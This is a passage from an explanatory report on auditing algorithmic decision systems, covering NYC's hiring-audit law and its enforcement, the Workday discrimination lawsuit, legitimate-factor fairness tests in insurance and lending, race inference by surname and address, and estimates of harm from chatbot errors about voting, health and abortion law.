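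The data behind the ratios were often poor. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. Some of the test data were fake scores from a random-number function, so audits based on them reveal nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's hiring tools, and many of the numbers were identical. The employers may have pooled their data, which the law allows, but the reports did not make this clear, so a job seeker could not tell how much of an audit described the employer that posted it.

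Many applicants had also not stated their race or sex. This affected 83% of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced and *x* applicants are unidentified, they put the group's true selection rate between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

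Both figures assume that all the unidentified applicants belong to the group. The lower one assumes they were all rejected, and the higher one that they all advanced. In the first example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could then be from 60/250 (24%) to 110/250 (44%). If the men's rate stayed at 40%, the ratio could be between 0.60 and 1.10.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages describe what is possible, not how many tools actually have a low ratio. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how often unidentified applicants advanced, which the law does not require.

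Tracking a tool over time is also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some new reports had replaced the old ones at the same web address. They recommend a central public archive.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem when it examined audits published by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

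In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt say that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law. One company could have several violations, so fewer than 17 companies may be at fault. The 32 companies came from lists of those known to have published audits, so the comparison shows that the city missed problems in published audits, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

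The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would miss many violations, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software assessed them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix its complaint process, review audits more thoroughly and check that employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

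So far there is little sign of stricter enforcement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still described enforcement as quiet and said it could tighten quickly if the city carried out the recommendations. The city has ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

### The Workday case

Local Law 144 holds employers responsible, not the vendors that build the tools. A lawsuit in California is testing whether a vendor can be liable under anti-discrimination laws. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and had been rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours or in the middle of the night, so he inferred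 that they were automatic.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Livermore Vine's *Workday facing discrimination lawsuit over AI hiring software* (2024) quotes her concern that companies could otherwise escape liability by handing hiring decisions to someone else or to AI. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining disparate impact claims require no proof of intent, only proof that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. A comparison of selection rates can serve as evidence of that harm.

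On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused Workday's request to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, summarise her decision:

- California's discrimination law can apply even to applicants who live and seek work elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California.
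- Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are liable.
- One plaintiff can argue that the software screens out people with health problems by using indirect signs such as medical leave.
- A claim about Asian American applicants and a claim that Workday discriminated in its own hiring cannot proceed, because the plaintiffs added them without permission.

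In the ruling, Lin decided only which allegations could go forward, not whether Workday's software discriminates. HR Dive reports that Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers control hiring.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group, which raises the problem of pooled data on a much larger scale. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024. At that volume, even a tiny gap in selection rates would be statistically significant, but a single ratio would combine thousands of jobs at employers that use the software in different ways.

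Workday makes a similar point in court filings from November 10, 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that each customer switches on and configures the three features in dispute. It also wants to break up the group of more than 15,000 people with age discrimination claims that Lin provisionally approved in May 2025, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. The data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, so their expert did not analyse age. An auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio for age without that information, even with millions of records.

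Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. Comparing each group's selection rates at the same employer with the feature on and off would be more informative. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

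### Illinois and Connecticut

Two states have passed laws on AI in hiring that focus on discrimination and notice instead of published audits. Illinois's House Bill 3773 took effect on January 1, 2026. Washington Legal Foundation explains that it bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for such a group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for certain decisions, although the state has postponed the rules that would specify how.

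Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 will require employers to tell applicants and employees about automated tools, including each tool's purpose, trade name and the personal data it uses. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, this framework takes effect on October 1, 2027. Under the same law, using such a tool is no defence against a discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that this provision took effect on October 1, 2026.

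Neither law requires employers to publish impact ratios. In Connecticut, courts may consider whether an employer tested its tools for bias, which gives employers a reason to calculate the ratios. But employers can keep the results private until someone sues.

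## Comparing outcomes after accounting for legitimate factors

An impact ratio can show that software advanced fewer women than men, but not whether the women who applied had less experience. To address that question, O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024), in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*, propose a method called Explainable Fairness, which compares groups' outcomes after accounting for legitimate factors. These are characteristics that people have openly accepted as proper reasons for different outcomes in a particular use case. Like the impact ratio, the method requires records of decisions but not the model.

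### How the method works

ORCAA's slides *Explainable Fairness* (2022) start from the principle that no group should fare better than others on average without a valid explanation. O'Neil presented the steps to insurance actuaries in 2026, as reported by Nibbelin (2026), in *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing*:

1. Choose the groups and the outcome, such as women's and men's scores from a résumé screener.
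2. Measure the raw gap between the groups.
3. Decide whether the gap is big enough to matter. This is the job of a regulator or another oversight body. If the gap is acceptable, the audit of that outcome ends there.
4. If it is not, the company proposes a factor that might justify it, such as years of experience, and the two sides argue about whether the factor is legitimate.
5. If the overseer accepts the factor, measure the gap again among people who are alike in that respect, and return to step 3.
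6. If the company runs out of acceptable explanations and a large gap remains, conclude that the system is unfair and act.

The threshold for action can be fixed, as in the four-fifths rule, or relative. In an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, ORCAA imagines a rule that would require companies to reduce their gender pay gap if it is above the industry average.

The choice of outcome to compare can decide an audit's result. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical need. An auditor who used cost as the outcome would have missed the harm.

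Leaving out a factor can also mislead, just as pooling records from different employers can. In O'Neil's example, men seemed to have a much better chance than women of getting into graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, but women tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

Whether a factor is legitimate depends on the use case. A credit score may be a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but O'Neil thinks it is probably inappropriate for deciding how long to pay disability benefits. The type of injury and the person's other illnesses are more clearly connected to recovery time. Even in lending, some factors are debatable. A lender might charge students more because of their major, but O'Neil points out that colleges may steer students towards certain majors to improve graduation rates.

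### A regression for car insurance

The 2022 slides show how to account for several factors at once, using car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, which is the amount an insurer pays out on a policy divided by the premium. A customer who pays $1,000 and receives $600 for a claim has a loss ratio of 0.6. Since the premium covers losses, expenses and profit,

loss ratio = 1 − expenses / premium − profit / premium

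An insurer can therefore charge riskier drivers more without lowering their loss ratio, as long as the premium rises in proportion to their claims. A low loss ratio for one group means its members pay more relative to what they get back. ORCAA thinks insurers might be able to justify a difference in expenses between racial groups, but probably not a difference in profit.

The first regression includes only race:

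loss ratio = *c* + *β*₁ × race + *ε*

Race is 1 for white, Asian and Pacific Islander customers and 0 for everyone else. The constant *c* is the average loss ratio of the second group, *β*₁ is the gap between the two groups, and *ε* is whatever the equation fails to predict about an individual policy. The second regression adds the value of the car and the customer's credit score:

loss ratio = *c* + *β*₁ × race + *β*₂ × car value + *β*₃ × credit score + *ε*

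Now *β*₁ is the gap in the loss ratio between customers in the two groups with the same car value and credit score. *β*₂ is the change in the loss ratio for each extra unit of car value when race and credit score stay the same, and *β*₃ is the change for each extra point of credit score when race and car value stay the same. The constant is now the predicted loss ratio for a customer in the second group with a worthless car and a credit score of zero, so it has no practical meaning.

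All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Average | White, Asian and Pacific Islander customers | Other customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Car value | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Credit score | 730 | 680 | 50 points |

The first regression gives *c* = 0.60 and *β*₁ = 0.10. Suppose the second gives *β*₁ = 0.03, *β*₂ = 0.02 for each $10,000 of car value, and *β*₃ = 0.001 for each point of credit score. The raw gap then splits into three parts:

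0.10 = 0.03 + (0.02 × 1) + (0.001 × 50)

Car value accounts for 0.02 of the gap and the credit score for 0.05, which leaves 0.03 unexplained. If the regulator set a threshold of 0.05 and accepted both factors, the insurer would pass. If the regulator accepted car value but rejected the credit score, the unexplained gap would be about 0.08 (assuming car value and credit score are unrelated within each group), and the insurer would fail on the same data.

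Car value is easier to defend than credit score because some costs of selling a policy are fixed and take up a larger share of the premium on a cheap car. In a comment on the slides, ORCAA's Jacob Appel wrote that auditors would probably have to allow car value even if it is highly correlated with race. An insurer cannot justify credit score here by saying that people with low scores make more claims, because the loss ratio already includes claims. It would have to show that these customers cost more to serve.

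The slides propose a balancing test for disputed factors:

(share of the variation in loss ratios that the factor predicts) / (share of the variation in the factor that race predicts)

If a credit score predicts 6% of the variation in loss ratios, and race predicts 3% of the variation in credit scores, dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of 2. The slides don't specify the ratio a factor needs to pass. The numerator is also flawed, because a credit score would predict loss ratios well if insurers made more profit from people with low scores. That would be a reason to reject the factor, but it would raise the ratio and help the factor pass.

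### Premiums in Washington, DC

ORCAA later applied the method to a whole market for DISB, the insurance regulator in Washington, DC. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* compares premiums, using records that the city's car insurers had to submit for 2019 to 2021. It focuses on policies covering one driver and one car.

White drivers paid $705 a year on average and Black drivers paid $1,031, a gap of $326. ORCAA then added factors to the regression one at a time, including the driver's age and driving record, the age of the car and the amount of coverage. With all of them included, the gap was still $271.

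DISB allowed a factor if nobody expected it to correlate strongly with race, or if it had a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible connection to insurance losses that an ordinary person could understand. It left the balancing test for later, but described an improved version that would weigh how much a factor acts as a proxy for race against how well it predicts the number or cost of claims, rather than the loss ratio.

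The list of factors was still debatable. DISB named marital status as a possible proxy for race but accounted for it anyway. It did not collect credit scores or homeownership discounts, so the study cannot show how much of the $271 these would explain. An industry representative told Congress that people with low credit scores brake and accelerate harder. DISB replied that it would accept hard braking itself as a factor, but that any proxy for it should have to pass a balancing test.

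The biggest difficulty is that Black drivers also had much higher losses. The results below cover the policies for which ORCAA could link premiums to claims.

| | Average premium | Average loss | Losses / premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black drivers | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 |
| White drivers | $710 | $256 | 0.36 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but insurers paid out 2.38 times as much on Black drivers' policies. If the outcome had been the loss ratio, as in the 2022 slides, the raw gap would have favored Black drivers. After paying claims but before expenses, insurers kept an average of $453 from a white driver's premium and $413 from a Black driver's.

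DISB argues that claims could not explain much of the $271 gap, because each claim raised the next premium by only about $30. But that estimate compares drivers who had paid the same premium the year before, and that premium already reflected how risky the insurer thought they were. The $30 therefore measures the effect of one new claim, not the full effect of risk on price.

The higher losses do not settle whether the premiums are fair, either. DISB suggests that wealthier drivers may pay for small repairs without making a claim, park off the street and drive on better roads. If so, a poorer driver who is just as careful would still cost the insurer more. A regulator could reasonably decide that insurers should charge for that risk, or that the city should reduce it or subsidise premiums.

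DISB set no threshold for an acceptable gap, so the study only measured the gap. In its announcement, *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (November 2024), DISB presented the findings as part of a continuing effort to remove barriers for consumers.

### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms, SB21-169, includes a legitimate-factor test in its definition of unfair discrimination. According to Mayer Brown, a law firm, a worse outcome for a protected group is unfair only if it exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs. The law leaves the details of its ban on discriminatory algorithms to rules from the state's insurance commissioner (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021).

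The Colorado Division of Insurance began with life insurance underwriting. Its draft testing rule of September 27, 2023, described in Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023), would have insurers compare approvals and prices between racial and ethnic groups. Insurers could account for policy type, death benefit size, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use, all of which the industry broadly accepts as relevant to price.

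Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*, set out the draft's two limits. An insurer would have to investigate further if a racial gap

- was statistically significant, with *p* below 0.05; and
- was more than 5 percentage points for approvals, or more than 5% of the average premium for prices.

In the further investigation, the insurer looks for proxies for race by running two regressions. The first includes traditional underwriting factors, non-traditional data and race, and the second leaves out race. Suppose a score based on shopping habits appears to raise the price by 2% in the first regression and by 6% in the second. The score was then partly standing in for race, and the insurer might have to change how it uses the score.

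Huang and Hooker object that statistical significance depends on the amount of data, so tiny gaps look alarming at large insurers and big gaps go unnoticed at small ones. The second limit, 5 percentage points, largely solves this problem for large insurers. If an insurer approves 80% of 100,000 white applicants and 79% of 100,000 Black applicants, the 1-point gap is statistically significant but below the limit, so the insurer passes.

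The main problem is with small insurers, whose gaps can be large without being statistically significant. Suppose one approves 160 of 200 white applicants (80%) and 146 of 200 Black applicants (73%). The gap is 7 points, but *p* is about 0.10, so this insurer passes too. Huang and Hooker would instead use an equivalence test, like the one in the audit of pain treatment, and require the insurer to show that its gap is within the limit. This insurer could not show that, because the 90% confidence interval for its gap runs from about 0 to 14 points.

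The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed a different test. As Huang and Hooker interpret it, the insurer would check whether knowing race helps predict actual outcomes better than the model and the approved factors alone. A model could pass even if it set higher premiums for Black customers, provided their actual risk was higher. This is the same disagreement as in Washington, where premiums and loss ratios lead to opposite conclusions.

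Colorado has still not adopted the testing rule. What it has adopted is Regulation 10-1-1, which covers how insurers govern their use of algorithms and outside data such as credit scores and driving data from sensors. Different requirements apply to different lines of insurance:

| Line of insurance | Governance rules | Required tests for unfair discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Life | In force since 2023 | Not yet adopted |
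| Private car | Compliance required by July 1, 2026 | Not yet adopted |
| Health benefit plans | Compliance required by July 1, 2026 | Not yet adopted |
| Homeowners | Not covered by Regulation 10-1-1 | Not yet adopted |

Colorado extended its AI governance regulation to car and health insurers in August 2025 (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation*, 2025). They must file a compliance report every year (Faegre Drinker, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations*). The rules also require board oversight (Actuarial Review). Health insurers must have a human involved in coverage decisions (Willkie, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). The law itself also covers homeowners insurance, according to the regulator's presentation *SB21-169 and Life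 Insurance* (2023).

The annual reports were supposed to describe each insurer's tests for discrimination. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused life insurers from including these descriptions for 2024 and 2025, and said it would expect them after that. It reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and now excuses life, car and health insurers until it adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the law passed, no results from tests under it appear to be public.

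### Fair-lending tests

US lenders have been making this kind of comparison for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and regulators have traditionally expected lenders to justify practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders check their models.

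All the interviewees who worked at lenders covered by the law described a compliance team. Typically, the team first rates how much a model could affect customers. It then reviews the model's inputs, which some lenders sort into a green list for those with a clear connection to credit, a yellow list for those that need more analysis, and a red list for those that are forbidden. For the riskiest models, the team also compares results between groups.

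Lenders' tests vary widely, and an engineer who had seen several of them was not sure that any two lenders tested in exactly the same way. Some lenders use the impact ratio, while others compare average scores. One lender compares the default rates that a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the historical gap. This builds past differences into the standard, whatever caused them.

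When lenders find a gap, many look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance.

This search can find alternatives that Explainable Fairness can miss. A credit score might account for the whole gap in loan approvals, but a model based on rent payments might predict defaults almost as well and approve more Black applicants. An auditor who only re-estimates the gap would not discover this. To look for such a model, the auditor would need detailed data on applicants and repayment, and time to train alternatives.

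The interviews also show how companies argue in private about which factors are legitimate. Lenders write memos for regulators to justify models that produce a gap. As an example of a business justification, one engineer cited Black applicants' lower credit scores, on the grounds that their observed default rates were higher. A lawyer said their institution often skipped the statistical test if a model used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change as a result. Compliance teams can recommend a fairer model, but executives can reject it.

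Interviewees mostly credited regular examinations by regulators, more than the threat of lawsuits, for the work lenders did. By contrast, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. But supervision can weaken quickly. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for unintentional discrimination from its main lending rule, although courts have consistently found that the 1974 law itself prohibits such discrimination. The study did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, so their practices may differ.

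### Can a legitimate factor hide discrimination?

The main objection to Explainable Fairness is that a factor can predict risk and still reflect past discrimination. If discrimination lowered Black people's credit scores, and lenders reject people with low scores, then accounting for the score may make the gap disappear from the regression even though just as many Black applicants are denied loans.

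ORCAA's article gives the example of FICO scores, the credit scores that US mortgage lenders commonly use. These scores have long rewarded people for paying a mortgage on time, but they began to count rent only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and decades of redlining, the practice of denying loans and insurance in minority neighbourhoods, made it harder for Black families to own homes. Yet when Federal Reserve researchers studied racial gaps in mortgage denials, they accounted for FICO scores along with loan size, the borrower's debts and home value. ORCAA objects that nobody openly discussed why these factors were legitimate.

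*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US enforcement actions, including lawsuits, complaints to regulators and government investigations. Two of them treated credit scores in opposite ways.

In 2021, New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. For each person who complained, the bank could point to factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments. The regulator also ran regressions and found no unlawful discrimination.

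In the other case, renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which scores tenants for landlords. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers tend to have lower credit scores because of historical disadvantages. They also made an argument specific to the use case, that a voucher guarantees the landlord a monthly payment, so the tenant's credit history should matter less. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores people with vouchers. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the credit score was a legitimate factor.

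Other cases used different evidence. Chien and colleagues write that courts usually look at the four-fifths rule and whether a gap is statistically significant, often together with regressions that account for legitimate business factors. Plaintiffs may also submit matched applications or check whether an input stands in for race. A company that justifies a gap can still lose if the plaintiffs show that an alternative would have met the same business need with less harm. The 15 cases are not a complete list, and many consist of allegations no court has tested.

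O'Neil and her colleagues accept the objection about credit scores. They call the choice of legitimate factors "a question of ethics and policy, not a math problem", and say that their method exposes such questions and sends them to the right people. They are right that a regression cannot answer these questions. A bank and a civil rights group could agree on every number in the regression and still disagree about whether credit scores are a legitimate factor, because the bank can correctly say that low scores predict missed payments and the group can correctly say that redlining helped cause the low scores.

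But this reply works only if the argument over which factors are legitimate is open. In O'Neil's 2026 account, the company proposes the factors and the regulator judges them, with no fixed role for the people who pay the higher price. DISB held a public hearing and asked for comments, so consumer groups could take part. In lending, the same argument happens in confidential memos and examinations. An auditor can at least publish the raw gap and show how it changes with each disputed factor, so that someone who rejects credit scores as a factor can see the gap without them.

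### When the records do not include race

Insurers and most lenders do not record their customers' race, so auditors have to infer it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. DISB and Colorado's draft rule use a version that adds the first name.

An invented example with only two groups shows how it works. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in this customer's neighbourhood, and twice as likely to have the customer's first name. The odds that the customer is Black are

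(40 / 60) × 4 × 2 ≈ 5.3 to 1, or a probability of about 84%

This assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. Even if the probabilities are right on average, about 16 of every 100 such customers would be white. ORCAA gave each driver in Washington the most likely label, so it would have counted all 100 as Black.

Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. Suppose Black drivers really pay $1,000 and white drivers $700. If 20% of the drivers labelled Black are white, and 10% of those labelled white are Black, the averages become

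labelled Black: (0.8 × $1,000) + (0.2 × $700) = $940

labelled white: (0.9 × $700) + (0.1 × $1,000) = $730

The auditor would report a gap of $210 instead of $300.

Mistakes in labelling drivers' race can make the price gap look bigger if they depend on where people live. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white drivers, and all the white drivers pay $700. Half of the Black drivers live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and pay $1,200. The other half live elsewhere and pay $800, so the true gap in average price is $300. If the method labels all the Black drivers who live elsewhere as white, the average is $1,200 for drivers labelled Black and $733 for those labelled white, and the measured gap grows to $467.

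An auditor therefore cannot assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. DISB had no self-reported race data to check its labels against, so the $271 gap could be too high or too low. In her OECD memo, O'Neil mentions two alternatives, surveying people directly or matching the records with another dataset that includes race. Even a survey of a few hundred customers would show how often the labels are wrong and whether mislabelled people pay unusual prices.

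Black and colleagues found that BISG had become standard in lending after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on it. Its use made it possible to test for racial gaps, but also gave lenders a reason not to ask people their race. There is no similar method for traits such as disability, so lenders mostly test for gaps by race and sex.

Missing records can also stop people from getting compensation. When the insurer Allstate settled a lawsuit in 2007 over higher premiums for minority customers, it could not notify the people affected individually because it had never recorded their race.

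### Getting the decision records

DISB was interested only in the results, so it did not ask the insurers to describe their pricing models or list the variables in them. But it could order the companies to hand over their records, which most outside auditors cannot do. Auditors can study mortgages without this power because US law requires lenders to publish data on individual loans. When applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023, they could cite earlier research based on those data.

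Company records can also be too crude for a fair comparison. Washington's insurers coded driving histories in so many ways that ORCAA reduced them to three categories: clean, minor or at-fault, and major. A driver with one minor violation is in the same category as a driver who has caused several crashes. If Black drivers in that category had more crashes on average, part of the $271 gap would reflect differences in driving records that the regression did not capture.

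## From error rates to harm and response

The $271 gap in Washington's car premiums is money that drivers have already paid. Most audit results don't measure harm this directly. If the housing association's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong notice period, the tenant may ignore the answer, check it with an adviser, or rely on it and lose their home. All three count the same in the chatbot's error rate. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world. To estimate harm in this sense, an auditor needs to know what happens to people after they receive a wrong answer.

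### The chain from error to harm

An auditor can split the problem into six links:

1. **Exposure.** How many people use the system in a situation where it could fail them?
2. **Error.** How often does it fail them?
3. **Reliance.** How many of those people act on the faulty output?
4. **Consequence.** How many end up worse off than they would otherwise have been?
5. **Severity.** How bad is the loss?
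6. **Remedy.** How many can get the mistake put right in time?

Leaving severity aside for a moment, the number of people with a lasting loss is

people exposed × error rate × share who rely on the error × share who lose something × share who get no remedy

Suppose 2,000 tenants a year ask the chatbot about eviction notices and 5% get a wrong answer. That is 100 people. If 60% of them rely on the answer, half of those lose something, and a third of the losers get it put right, 20 people have a lasting loss:

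2,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 20

The same chatbot might give the wrong office hours to 20% of the people who ask. This error rate is four times as high, but each error usually causes only a wasted trip, while some of the 20 tenants may have lost their homes.

Some studies already sort errors by their likely consequences. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on a test of seven chatbots, which the Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, so the number of voters at risk also depends on how many use each chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts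 of the findings.

*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a medical study that focuses on how severe the harm from chatbots' advice could be. The study compared chatbots' advice on 100 clinical cases with a standard set by 29 doctors. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are more useful than a plain error rate, but they don't measure how many patients are harmed. A doctor may reject a dangerous recommendation that a patient at home may have no reason to doubt.

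### Harms that the usual measures miss

The chain starts with an error, but some harms occur without one. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms described in them into five categories. The table applies these categories to the housing chatbot.

| Category | Meaning | Example | How an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | People unfairly lose money, opportunities or other resources | A tenant gets a wrong deadline and loses their home | Questions with known answers, then follow-up with tenants |
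| Quality of service | The system works worse for some groups | Tenants who write in dialect get vaguer replies | Paired tests, or error rates by group |
| Representational | The system demeans or stereotypes a group | The chatbot assumes that a tenant with a foreign name is on benefits | Review of the wording of replies |
| Interpersonal | The system damages relationships or helps one person hurt another | An abusive partner reads a saved chat and learns that the tenant plans to leave | Interviews and red teaming |
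| Social system | The system damages society or deepens inequality | So many tenants hear the same wrong rule that few contest evictions | Court and housing records over several years |

Error rates, paired tests and impact ratios mostly cover the first two rows. Paired tests can reveal some stereotypes, but a reply that insults everyone equally would pass. Interpersonal harms are harder to find because they can occur even when the reply is completely accurate. The abusive partner learns of the tenant's plans from the saved conversation, whatever the chatbot answered. Harms to society may not be visible in any one conversation, and an audit of a single deployment is poorly suited to measuring them.

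Bandy's review classified what systems do wrong and found that auditors' main concerns were discrimination and distortion. Shelby and colleagues point out that such lists often give little help in identifying who gets hurt. Their own categories overlap, and about 80% of the articles they read described more than one type of harm, so an auditor who added up the harms in each category would count some people twice.

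### An audit of answers about abortion law

Metaxa's research group has tried to use error rates to estimate how many people are at risk. The group presented its audit of LLM answers about abortion, *Auditing LLM Responses in a Complex Policy Landscape*, at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Abortion rules have varied widely between US states since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and a wrong answer about them can matter a great deal.

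In an earlier pilot, *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the law in Alabama, which bans abortion; Pennsylvania, which allows it until 24 weeks with many restrictions; and New Jersey, which sets no limit. They built the ground truth from state laws and from KFF, the Guttmacher Institute and the Center for Reproductive Rights, which track those laws. They based six questions, such as whether a state has a waiting period, on Reddit posts, and asked each model every question three times per state. Of the 108 full-length replies, 34% were incorrect and 45% left out something relevant.

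They also required one-word answers to four questions. One asked whether a person has to wait for a D&C, which doctors use for abortions and other purposes. Where the answer depended on the reason for the procedure, the researchers marked both "yes" and "no" as wrong and accepted only a refusal to answer without more information. A chatbot that followed the instruction to answer yes or no was bound to fail, so part of the error rate came from the test's design.

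The full audit covered all 50 states. As Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's interview, the researchers recorded how each state's law applied to different procedures and weeks of pregnancy, and which exceptions it made, such as after a sexual assault. They then compared thousands of chatbot replies with this record. Accuracy averaged around 78% across the states. It was 99% in Vermont but only 44% in North Dakota, which is worse than random guessing if the questions had yes-or-no answers.

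Metaxa calls the pattern a "double burden", because the states with the most restrictions also had the least accurate answers. The pilot had found the reverse, with the most incorrect answers for New Jersey, which has hardly any restrictions. In one of them, ChatGPT invented a 24-hour waiting period. Most of the pilot's questions were about restrictions, and a chatbot has more opportunity to make them up for a state that has few. With three states and six questions, the choice of questions could easily decide which state looked worst.

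### Where the 1.3 million comes from

The researchers then combined their results with data on pregnancies by state and week. Metaxa says over 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect information from chatbots at any given time, and calls this estimate extremely conservative.

The size of the number suggests how they reached it. At an average error rate of 22%, it takes about 5.9 million people asking to produce 1.3 million wrong answers:

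1,300,000 / 0.22 ≈ 5,900,000

This is rough, since the average gives small states the same weight as large ones. But the United States has something like 5.5 million pregnancies in a whole year, so the estimate seems to assume that nearly everyone who is pregnant asks a chatbot about abortion law. Most of them do not want an abortion and may never ask. The estimate also appears to rest on these assumptions:

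- People ask the questions that the auditors asked, in similar words.
- They use the chatbots that the auditors tested, and those have not changed since.
- Only pregnant people ask. In reality partners, parents and friends ask too, which would raise the number.

Metaxa does not mention adjusting for how many people ask or how many act on the reply. The 1.3 million is therefore better understood as the number who would get a wrong answer if they all asked. The table shows how this number falls under more modest assumptions. The one-in-six row uses a 2024 survey figure, cited by Encarnación and Metaxa, for the share of adults who use language models for searches such as medical information. The assumption that half of people act on the answer is invented.

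| Share who ask | People who get a wrong answer | People who act on it, if half do |
|---|---|---|
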